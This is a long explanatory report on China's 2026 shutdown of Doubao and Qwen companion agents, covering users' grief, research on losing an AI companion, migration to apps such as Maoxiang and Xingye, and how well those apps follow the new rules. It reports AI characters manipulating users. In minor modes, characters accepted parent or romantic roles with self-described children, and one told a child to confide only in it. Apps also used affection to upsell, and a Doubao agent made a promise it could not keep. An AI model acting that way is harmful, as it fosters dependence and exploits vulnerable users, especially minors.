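The users who spoke to reporters mostly described losing a companion agent as a breakup or a death. Some complained to the companies and the authorities or tried to rebuild the character elsewhere. Some parents were relieved. Interviews and posts show that the shutdown distressed people, but it is unclear how common the distress was because nobody appears to have published a survey of the three apps' former agent users.

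### What the agents had meant to people

A woman in Tianjin wrote a memorial post on Rednote for the "AI husband" she had built and talked to for two years. She told it small details of her day, and it replied with encouragement such as "You've worked hard today." She wrote that he wasn't real, but that a string of code had given her the greatest emotional support. The Straits Times reported the post in early July, and ChinaTechNews' *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026) includes an excerpt.

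Yan Yongqi, the 19-year-old student with a Doubao boyfriend, gave Bloomberg a fuller account, published in The Star as *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026). She tried an agent for fun in May 2025, then adapted it into her own. They exchanged 280,000 messages, roughly 650 a day. Yan had little dating experience and said the agent had let her feel unconditional love. She compared the shutdown notice to "being told the date of my lover's death" and said she had felt unable to go on living.

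A 24-year-old postgraduate from Kunming, surnamed Li, had modelled her agent on Scaramouche, a character from the video game Genshin Impact. She started using it at college to cope with stress and was soon talking to it for more than five hours a day, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Li credited the agent with pulling her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". She understood the business and regulatory reasons for the closure, but felt that such a blunt ending disregarded users' rights and emotional investment.

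Another woman, surnamed Chen, told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao agent on an ex-boyfriend she could no longer contact. She described his background and habits of speech and uploaded recordings of his voice, so Doubao apparently let users clone other people's voices as well as their own. She and the agent exchanged more than 35,000 messages in about eight months. At first the agent let her say things she had kept to herself, but it became an addiction and made her cling to the past. It was also more attentive than her ex, and she began to value it above her memories of him.

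Just Security and Bloomberg both mention users who had re-created dead relatives, and Bloomberg adds that some had uploaded recordings of the dead person's voice. Neither report describes any of these users individually or includes an interview with one, so it is unclear whether they experienced the shutdown as a second bereavement.

It is also unclear whether Ruirui, the bullied high-school student, lost her character. Economic Observer doesn't name the app she used or describe her reaction to the closures. She could unlock functions by chatting more or paying, which sounds more like a dedicated companion app than Doubao, and she may have used one that stayed open. She modelled the character on a favourite singer and gave it one basic rule, that it was not allowed to look down on her. When she mentioned her leg condition, it described a trip abroad on which it would push her along at sunset.

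A 15-year-old Doubao user in Shanghai, who used the pseudonym An Xu, had turned to her companion because she was lonely. She told The Information that she saw it as family, "even as a lover". She expected to feel much worse without it. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors would have ended that relationship even if ByteDance had kept the feature for adults.

Bagel Su, a 21-year-old student, cried every day in the week before July 15. Her Doubao boyfriend told her that he wanted her to move on but would find a way to come back, according to *The Grief Nobody Counted* by rawveg, which summarises an August interview by the news site Rest of World. A model playing a devoted boyfriend could easily write such a promise, although it had no means of keeping it.

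Evangeline Qi, 24, started extracting her AI boyfriend's memories to rebuild him on another platform, and compared the interruption to a long-distance relationship. Lumi Yu, 21, told Bloomberg that she no longer wanted to invest emotionally in any AI tool because regulators or companies could always take it away. She planned to take up hobbies instead.

### Complaints and proposals

Fu (2026), in *'I still miss him'*, reported for the Associated Press that some users deleted the apps in protest and others urged people to call the authorities and the companies. Chen joined a group of users defending their rights. The ByteDance employee who spoke to Economic Observer confirmed that the closure led to a series of customer complaints. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, found that some Weibo users objected because of their long companionship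 with the agents, while others accepted the closure as sensible for business and compliance.

Some people suspected that the government wanted women to stop dating AI companions and have children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told Fu that any app absorbing enough to keep women from giving birth gets banned. Song was not deeply attached to AI herself, but she had relied on it for advice when she moved to the city and knew nobody her age.

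Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, gave this suspicion some support. He told the Wall Street Journal that regulators worried chatbots "could take people out of the marriage market", according to ThePrint's *China has banned AI companions. Will it help boost fertility rates?* But the rules allow AI partners for adults, which would be odd if the main purpose were to raise the birth rate.

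The discussion produced several alternatives to closure:

Some users asked the companies to let them pay to keep their agents, and Chen said she would be "very willing to pay" if Doubao reopened the feature. A fee might have made private conversations easier to supervise if it reduced the number of users, but not otherwise.

The companies could have limited companions to adults who had verified their identity. China already uses its national ID system to put minors into a restricted mode in games. Just Security points out that minors can get around such checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number. Age checks also don't address dependence among adults, which the companies would still have had to monitor.

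Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. Companies could have given users a longer transition only by announcing the shutdown earlier, because any agent still running after July 15 had to meet the new rules.

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, and told Fu she never got to say goodbye. Yan and Su spent the days before the deadline grieving. A three-month countdown might have let Li Linlin say goodbye, but it might also have prolonged the other two women's distress.

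### Did the closure protect users or harm them?

Many arguments for the closure are arguments for the rules. Wang Jiang, who heads the China Cyberspace Research Institute, argued in an article for the CAC that companion services comfort people but expose them to serious risks. In the passage Bloomberg quotes, Wang warned that long use can cause addiction, draw people away from others and weaken their empathy and ability to handle disagreement. For example, an AI boyfriend who always gives in offers users little practice at resolving arguments.

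Supporters can also cite the Tencent Research Institute, which reported in April that more than 70% of young internet users in China had experienced dependence on AI at some point, and that about 23% relied on it regularly or habitually. The Star doesn't give the sample size or define dependence, and the figures cover much more than companion agents.

The shutdown relieved some parents who had worried about their young children's use of AI companions, according to Just Security, which gives no figure. 环球网 had reported similar worries before the rules existed. It described a mother surnamed Zhao who uninstalled an AI app after about three months and heard about similar experiences from other parents when she posted about it. One fear was that children used to such comfortable conversations would struggle to interact with real people.

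Critics mostly accept that dependence is a risk, but object to how the companies responded. Ending a service within days is likely to hurt users who have become dependent on it more than casual users. Chen Yu favours better regulation over outright bans and says companies have to consider "the impact of a sudden rupture". Just Security supports regulating emotional dependence, but warns that rules like China's can lead companies to make blunt decisions that harm people who rely on the service.

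The company also has a duty to intervene when a user seems suicidal, but once it has closed the agent, it has no conversation in which to notice the user's distress, even if the closure caused it.

The critics also complain that adults lost their companions because of risks to children. This is a fair criticism of the companies but not of the rules, which ban such companions only for minors. Risks to children were only part of the reason for the closures, since the companies were also required to prevent dependence among adults.

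Chen's experience supports both sides. She called her use an addiction, and the shutdown ended a relationship that she had not ended herself. But she then tried to move the agent to Maoxiang and paid for another version of her ex on a different platform, so the shutdown added grief without ending her dependence. Yu's decision to take up hobbies is closer to what supporters might hope for, but she said she made it because platforms were unreliable, and she described withdrawal as too painful to go through again.

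TechRadar's *China is banning AI-generated companions to encourage users to form real-life relationships* reported that therapists thought the change was for the best. They may be right about some users in the long run, but showing this would require evidence of how people fared months later.

### What the survey of 8,500 students found

The most widely cited evidence about minors comes from the China Youth and Children Research Center. It surveyed more than 8,500 primary and secondary school students in seven regions, including Beijing, Guangdong and Henan, between June and August 2025. More than 60% had used AI, and nearly one in five used it regularly, as Zou (2026), in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*, reported. The answers most relevant to companions were:

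- 46.4% would rather talk to AI than to real people when upset
- more than 35% chatted with AI or shared their feelings with it
- 21% had experienced anxiety from using AI too much
- 20.5% wanted to rely on AI for thinking instead of using their own minds, rising to 22.8% among rural students

Some of these percentages probably leave out students who had never used AI. Zou also reports that 71% used AI for homework, but only just over 60% had used it at all, so the 71% probably refers only to users. If the same is true of the 46.4%, it amounts to about 28% of all the students. Just Security reports that around 20% of minors preferred AI to people, but describes them as wanting to chat only with AI, so this figure probably comes from a different question.

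Either figure is high enough to take seriously, but the survey covered AI in general, including homework tools, and did not separate out students with companion agents. Students also answered only once, so the results cannot show whether talking to AI isolates children or whether children talk to AI because nobody else is available. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, said that rural children whose parents were absent were more prone to becoming dependent.

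Sun recommended less drastic measures than a shutdown, including AI-free study time, family activities and training in social skills. Only a little over 30% of families in the survey had set any rules for using AI, according to 环球网.

### What research shows about losing a companion

The closest precedents are from 2023. That February, the American companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. The app kept running, but users described their companions as cold or "lobotomized". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found depression and traumatic responses among these users.

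Later in 2023, the companion app Soulmate shut down completely. Communication researcher Jaime Banks questioned 58 users around the time of the shutdown. Some had withdrawn from their companions in advance, while others told them what was about to happen. In one scene that users planned, the user and companion would sit on a sofa holding hands until the servers went off. Most described the loss as both emotional and technical, and some considered it a figurative or literal death, 爱范儿 reports.

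The case Banks studied is the closest match to the Chinese shutdown, because in both, users knew the end was coming and could not prevent it. But the study covers 58 people who agreed to discuss their loss, so it cannot show how most users reacted.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied a wider range of endings, including model updates, bans and users' own decisions to leave. They collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and chatbots. A language model picked out 86,551 that might discuss an ending, and the researchers analysed about 800 by hand until they stopped finding new patterns. The 86,551 posts are not a count of grieving users, because in a test on 500 posts, the researchers considered 27 of the 68 that the model flagged irrelevant.

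Researchers found that people who wrote about a companion as a person, with a name and a gendered pronoun, tended to express more intense grief. People who believed they could reverse the change often got stuck trying to fix it. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new system, watched the companion fail again, and described being addicted to the cycle. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, and those who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

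If the same pattern holds in China, Doubao's three months of read-only access, ByteDance's suggestion of Maoxiang and Alibaba's talk of "maintenance" may have made the loss harder to accept by keeping people trying to restore a companion. But removing the conversations at once would also have been cruel, and users wanted to keep them.

The MIT researchers propose designing an ending into the product from the start. A companion could, for example, have a limited life cycle and help the user build relationships with people. The researchers made sample screens to illustrate the idea but did not test whether such endings reduce grief. Their evidence comes from people who chose to post on Reddit, and it shows which reactions occurred together but not what caused them.

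Two other studies examine the use of AI companions rather than their loss, and their results seem to conflict. A 2026 study of 1,131 Character.AI users found lower well-being among people who used the app mainly for companionship, especially those with few real-life social contacts. The researchers also analysed 4,664 conversations donated by 237 of these users, according to 爱范儿. A survey of 612 companion-app users in mainland China linked attachment to less loneliness and higher well-being, The Next Web reports.

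Neither study can show whether companions help or harm users, because unhappy people may seek them out and people who benefit may become more attached. The studies also cannot show what happens to users when a companion disappears. A person could be worse off for having used a companion and still suffer when a company removes it.

### How common was the distress?

Chinese users were already mourning AI partners before the July shutdown. Yang's *'Cyber heartbreak' wave sweeps China social media* described young people writing eulogies in April for companions that system updates had changed or server closures had erased. So the new rules and the publicity around them don't fully explain the reaction in July.

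The published interviews cover only about ten people, nearly all women or girls between 15 and 26. Reporters look for people with a story to tell, and users who felt little had no reason to post about it. Older users are almost entirely missing from the coverage, although the rules encourage AI companionship for the elderly. Just Security cites research in which even short chatbot conversations eased loneliness among isolated older people.

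The entrepreneur who had closed a companion company told Economic Observer that most users were not deeply attached. Many opened a series of characters each day and wrote one or two sentences or nothing. This account reflects one person's experience with a product aimed mainly at users abroad, but it helps balance interviews with people who talked to an agent for hours a day.

ByteDance has not published how many people returned to reread their agents' conversations before October 15, a figure that would partly measure the reaction.

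## Where did displaced users go, and do the replacements follow the rules?

Users who wanted a new companion mostly discussed apps made for role-play and companionship, such as ByteDance's Maoxiang and MiniMax's Xingye. Nobody has published a count of how many moved, but Maoxiang's user numbers suggest that only a small fraction of Doubao's users settled there. In July and August, reporters found that the replacement apps followed the new rules unevenly and that many did little to check users' ages. No fine under the Interim Measures appears to have been reported by the end of November.

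Doubao's agents closed soon after 7 p.m. on July 15 and Qwen's late that night, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). Users had already spent days comparing apps and asking how to transfer a character's personality. The newspaper found that the most discussed destinations were Maoxiang, Xingye, 筑梦岛 (Zhumengdao) and 芋泥Neko.

### What Maoxiang offers and what it costs

ByteDance launched Maoxiang in March 2024. As in Doubao's agent feature, users describe a character's identity and personality and then talk to it. They can also play through ready-made stories. The characters post social media updates, keep diaries and turn conversations with the user into a novel, according to 虎嗅's *字节最没存在感APP，年轻人抢着充钱* (2026).

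Maoxiang limits how long users can chat for free. One person who tried it as a replacement for Doubao told Economic Observer that the app's "energy" ran out after 15 to 20 minutes. The user could then wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month. Waits ranged from just over ten minutes to several tens of minutes. With 30-minute waits between 20-minute chats, two hours of free conversation would take four and a half hours.

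A subscription also buys longer voice calls, a livelier chat mode and replies that aren't slowed at busy times. Users pay separately for many extras in a virtual currency called Cat Food (猫粮), at 100 units to the yuan. A chapter of a novel based on the user's chats costs 98 units. One user told the business outlet DT商业观察, whose article 虎嗅 republished, that she had bought 400 chapters.

Charges for a more expressive "heartbeat mode" (心动模式) could add up faster. 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), a republished Beijing News investigation, describes an unnamed app that allowed five free uses of this mode a day and then charged two units of its currency per use. The app is probably Maoxiang, because the mode, the currency's value and the subscription price all match.

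Yan Yongqi, the student with a Doubao boyfriend, had exchanged about 650 messages a day with the agent. If half were the agent's replies and each reply counted as one use, the same number of messages in heartbeat mode would cost about 190 yuan a month. She could have used a cheaper mode, but her Doubao agent had been free.

### Why Doubao users complained about Maoxiang

Maoxiang's store page filled with one-star reviews as Doubao's agents were closing. The user who spoke to Economic Observer gave up on Maoxiang because it had a different interface, showed advertisements and felt less immersive.

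Many newcomers also wanted a particular character back, which Maoxiang could not provide without the agent's memory. Sixth Tone describes the three months after the shutdown as a period for migrating characters to Maoxiang, but also reports that the two apps' servers were not connected. Users therefore probably had to rebuild their characters by hand from the settings and some old messages. Chen had modelled an agent on her ex-boyfriend, and neither her Maoxiang version nor the one she paid for elsewhere felt the same to her.

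Existing Maoxiang users answered the bad reviews by pointing out that most of the paid extras had never existed on Doubao. This is a fair defence of charging for diaries and novels, since former Doubao users who ignore them have lost nothing. The argument is weaker for the energy limit, which restricts the ordinary conversation that Doubao's agents had offered free.

One long-standing user told DT商业观察 that Maoxiang had few advertisements in 2024 but later showed them as often as every two or three minutes. She also found that the writing in heartbeat mode had become bland, and moved to Google's Gemini. Another long-standing user left after customer service ignored her request for a refund of 200 units, worth two yuan. Before leaving, she paid someone about 200 yuan to export her novels.

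### Xingye, smaller apps and general-purpose models

Xingye is the closest alternative to Maoxiang. Both apps have plots, scenes and a role for the user, which makes them more like games than Doubao's agents were. A frequent user, Ms Liu, told Beijing Daily that the main attraction was being the story's protagonist instead of a bystander. That may suit someone who used Doubao for fantasy role-play better than someone who wanted to tell Lan, the night-shift nurse, about a bad day at work.

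Xingye also charges for content about the user's relationship with a character. After a reporter exchanged about ten messages with a new character, the app announced that the character's files contained new secrets and suggested they might be about the user. Reading them cost 400 diamonds, or four yuan. Other purchases included a record of a declaration of love for 200 diamonds and an anniversary memory for 350.

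These small payments bring in substantial revenue. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax's prospectus. The two apps took in about $7.6 million from purchases and subscriptions, or a little over $5 per paying user.

Smaller companies saw the shutdown as a chance to win customers. Beijing Daily reported that several were advertising to Doubao and Qwen users, and *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* (2026), an article by 娱乐资本论 on 钛媒体, covers the competition for them. Some companies offered import tools and promised continuity. An import tool can save a user hours of copying, but the new app still runs on a different model, so the character will be similar at best.

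Importing also means giving a year or more of private conversation to a company the user may never have heard of. The Interim Measures formally protect that data, but a small provider may be slower to comply or may close. The companion app MoMood, for example, suspended its whole service on May 21 to make changes. It was running again by July 14, but a user who had just lost a Doubao agent had good reason to worry about a second interruption.

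Other users built companions with general-purpose models. They could put the character's description and selected old messages into an ordinary chat, which avoided an app's energy limits and paid plot twists, but they had to maintain the character's memory themselves. There are only a few individual accounts of this, and no estimate of how many people did it.

### How many people moved?

Maoxiang is too small to have absorbed many of Doubao's users. It has had between 1 and 2 million monthly users for most of its existence, with a peak of just over 3 million, according to figures 虎嗅 published in October. The number fell during 2025 and has been fairly stable over the past year. If 1% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users had moved to Maoxiang and stayed, it would have gained 3.8 million users, more than its previous peak.

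This does not rule out a short-lived rush in July, because someone who installs an app and leaves after two days barely affects its long-term numbers. It also does not show what happened at Xingye or the many smaller apps. A few hundred thousand people could have moved without changing the overall figures much.

Maoxiang's strong revenue is not evidence of migration either. It was already China's top-earning AI app on iOS in the first quarter of 2026, before ByteDance announced the shutdown. In August it earned about four times as much per monthly user on iOS as Xingye or Zhumengdao, but this may mainly reflect spending by established customers.

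The main apps' user numbers are even harder to interpret. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026), which uses data from the research firm Xsignal, puts Doubao at 529 million monthly users in July, up 0.17% from June. Qwen, listed under its Chinese name, lost about 30 million users, falling 14.55% to 177 million. Xsignal's total for Doubao is much higher than QuestMobile's 382 million, so the two firms evidently count differently.

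Thirteen of the 20 largest AI apps also lost users in July, so Qwen's decline may not be a reaction to the shutdown. DeepSeek's user count fell by 15.9%, slightly more than Qwen's. The July figures also include anyone who opened Doubao or Qwen on July 1, even if they deleted the app on July 15. August figures would be a better test, although most people who lost an agent probably still had other uses for the app.

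The available data also suggest that companion users are a more varied group than those interviewed in the press, who are mostly young women. More than half of Maoxiang's users are women, but 43.4% of all users are over 35, according to 虎嗅. Older users who lost an agent may have attracted less attention.

### Did the replacements check users' ages?

When the rules took effect, the most popular replacements still let new users start without proving their age. Beijing Daily tested several apps and published the results on July 16 in *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). The table includes these results and a July 14 test of MoMood that Southern Metropolis Daily described in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

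| App | ID check when a new user started | What the app offered minors |
|---|---|---|
| Maoxiang | No | Educational characters, but their chats would not open |
| Xingye | No | A small selection of characters; closed from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |
| Zhumengdao | No | 40 minutes a day; a few simulation games for ages 9 to 15 |
| MoMood | Yes | English practice or emotional guidance |
| EVE | Yes | Nothing; adults only |

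Maoxiang's July 15 privacy policy said ByteDance "may" require age verification, as Just Security points out, which left the company considerable freedom over whether to check. Users could enter minor mode by identifying themselves as underage, but otherwise using it was largely up to them or a guardian. The Interim Measures require providers to take effective steps to identify minors, and a company that waits for children to identify themselves would struggle to meet that standard.

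Maoxiang did more than the policy committed it to. It could detect from a conversation that a user might be a child and display a warning, but Beijing Daily found that it did not then restrict the account. Some underage users said an update had forced them to verify their identity, so ByteDance may have been introducing checks gradually.

The app's minor mode also seems to have changed quickly. On July 14, the day before the rules took effect, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) reported that a Maoxiang character in minor mode had agreed to be the user's father and told the supposed child to confide only in him. From July 15, a provider could not lawfully offer a minor a virtual father, and encouraging a child to confide in nobody else is close to the dependence the rules are meant to prevent.

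Just Security, citing Beijing Daily, reports that only four characters remained in Maoxiang's minor mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. When Beijing Daily tried to chat with the educational characters on display, the app showed a message that the function was unavailable to minors, so a child in minor mode at that point apparently could not chat at all.

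The Beijing News investigation republished by 羊城派 suggests that ByteDance had repaired the tutors and tightened its age check by mid-August. One of the eight unnamed apps it tested required an ID check for adult use and let minors talk to the same four kinds of tutor. This was probably Maoxiang, which would mean the app had become much stricter within about a month.

In the August test, six of the eight apps let the reporters into adult mode without verifying their age. The other two checked IDs, but a determined minor could still get past the checks. Some apps did not let users enter an age below 18, so they treated everyone as an adult.

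### Did minor mode work?

All ten apps that Southern Metropolis Daily tested before July 15 had a minor mode, but none completely prevented characters from acting as the user's partner or relative. Some characters accepted a romantic relationship immediately. Others refused at first but agreed later in the conversation, even though the user had said they were a minor.

Zhumengdao was the only one of the ten apps to offer a crisis hotline when a reporter expressed extreme distress. But in its mode for minors, a character meant to give compliments agreed to be the user's partner and pressed the user to tell everyone about the relationship.

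These results came from the day before the rules applied, so they show how prepared the companies were but not whether they broke the new law. The August test is stronger evidence of compliance or noncompliance. In one app's minor mode, a character in a story about a young inventor played along when a reporter addressed her as a lover, and the app recommended paid features three times within 11 exchanges. 羊城派 does not name the app, but the closing hours and a study-themed story match what Beijing Daily found in Xingye.

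The same article describes Zhou Qi, a final-year middle school student who had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She talked to its characters for two to three hours on school days and at least five during holidays, mostly through adult accounts, and the ban on virtual partners did not stop her in practice. She had spent nearly 300 yuan and considered herself emotionally dependent.

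Where the restrictions worked, children could lose a companion as Doubao's users had. One minor told Beijing Daily that after selecting "under 18", they could no longer talk to their long-standing characters, which had disappeared from their profile. The Beijing News article *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) reports that another self-described minor complained that an app had restricted, without notice, the romantic characters they had paid for. The rules required companies to end such relationships but did not stop them from giving notice or refunds.

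### Did adults get the required protections?

The apps were quicker to add time reminders than to deal with subtler problems. In the test before July 15, most of the ten apps gave no reminder about long use. When the rules took effect, Beijing Daily found that Maoxiang and Zhumengdao both showed the required reminder after two hours of use.

Beijing Daily reported that Xingye marked its characters as AI in small, greyish-white text that almost disappeared against some backgrounds. The newspaper's reporter saw no further reminder during a conversation. When the reporter called the number Xingye listed for reporting harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

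It is harder to judge whether the apps' sales methods broke the rules. Article 8 bars providers from using emotional manipulation to push users into decisions that harm their interests. A pop-up offering a character's secrets for four yuan uses curiosity and affection to make a sale, but so do many games and television dramas. A regulator would have a stronger case if the app aimed these offers at people who were distressed or already spending more than they could afford.

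*拟人化互动服务之变* reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said the hardest part of applying the rules was the unclear threshold for intervention. Companies have no numerical standard for when an app is encouraging addiction or when a user's mood requires a person to step in. By contrast, regulators can easily check whether a label is legible or a complaints line works.

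### Have regulators enforced the rules?

The clearest action against companion apps came before July 15. In May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district had EchoMe removed from app stores after Southern Metropolis Daily exposed problems with it, and the app had not returned by July 21. Zhumengdao added age confirmation and announced further changes on July 13. These cases show that regulators and publicity could change companies' behaviour, but neither case involved a penalty under the Interim Measures.

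Some companies did not change enough. After July 15, reporters repeatedly checked 喵呜小手机, another app from the original investigation, and found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including some it presented as minors.

The CAC responded on July 20 by announcing a wider, four-month campaign of inspections to protect minors online, as Southern Metropolis Daily reported in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). The first phase covered AI characters that produced suggestive or vulgar content. In the second, officials were to check how users entered and left minor modes, whether those modes contained addictive features, and whether app stores' sections for minors included unsuitable apps.

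That campaign should have ended around late November, but there appear to be no published results for companion apps and no public reports of a company receiving a summons, fine or closure order under the Interim Measures. Regulators may have issued warnings privately, which would be a normal first step. It is also unclear whether Maoxiang or Xingye has filed its safety assessment, although both had far more than 100,000 monthly users.

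### Did the shutdown reduce dependence or move it?

The shutdown probably did both, but for different people. Someone who chatted with a Doubao agent a few times a week had little reason to install another app, learn how it worked and put up with its advertisements. People who were deeply attached had much more reason to try, as Chen did on two platforms. So the number of companion users could have fallen while many of the most dependent continued.

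Displaced users who moved went to apps whose income depends more directly on users' attachment to characters. A 30-year-old Maoxiang user told DT商业观察 that she talked to characters for several hours on workdays and up to ten hours on days off. She spent nearly 500 yuan in one month in 2025. Another user was unhappy with the app but stayed because she could not bear to leave her favourite characters. Neither came from Doubao, but displaced users could become similarly attached.

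Limits on free use might help some people stop, since a person who has to wait half an hour may go to bed instead. But the limits do least for those who most want to continue, because they can pay to remove them. 虎嗅 reports that Maoxiang users averaged 14.8 minutes a day in July, compared with 11.6 for Doubao. That modest difference is weak evidence about heavy users, and without figures for the same people before and after July 15, nobody can tell whether their use rose or fell.

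Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told Beijing Daily that regulators should bring companion apps into the system that limits children's gaming. He also wanted approved services to charge a clear subscription fee, and he called for a temporary ban on apps that start free and then press users to pay to unlock more. A flat subscription would remove the incentive to interrupt conversations with purchase offers, but companies would still earn more from users who could not bring themselves to cancel.
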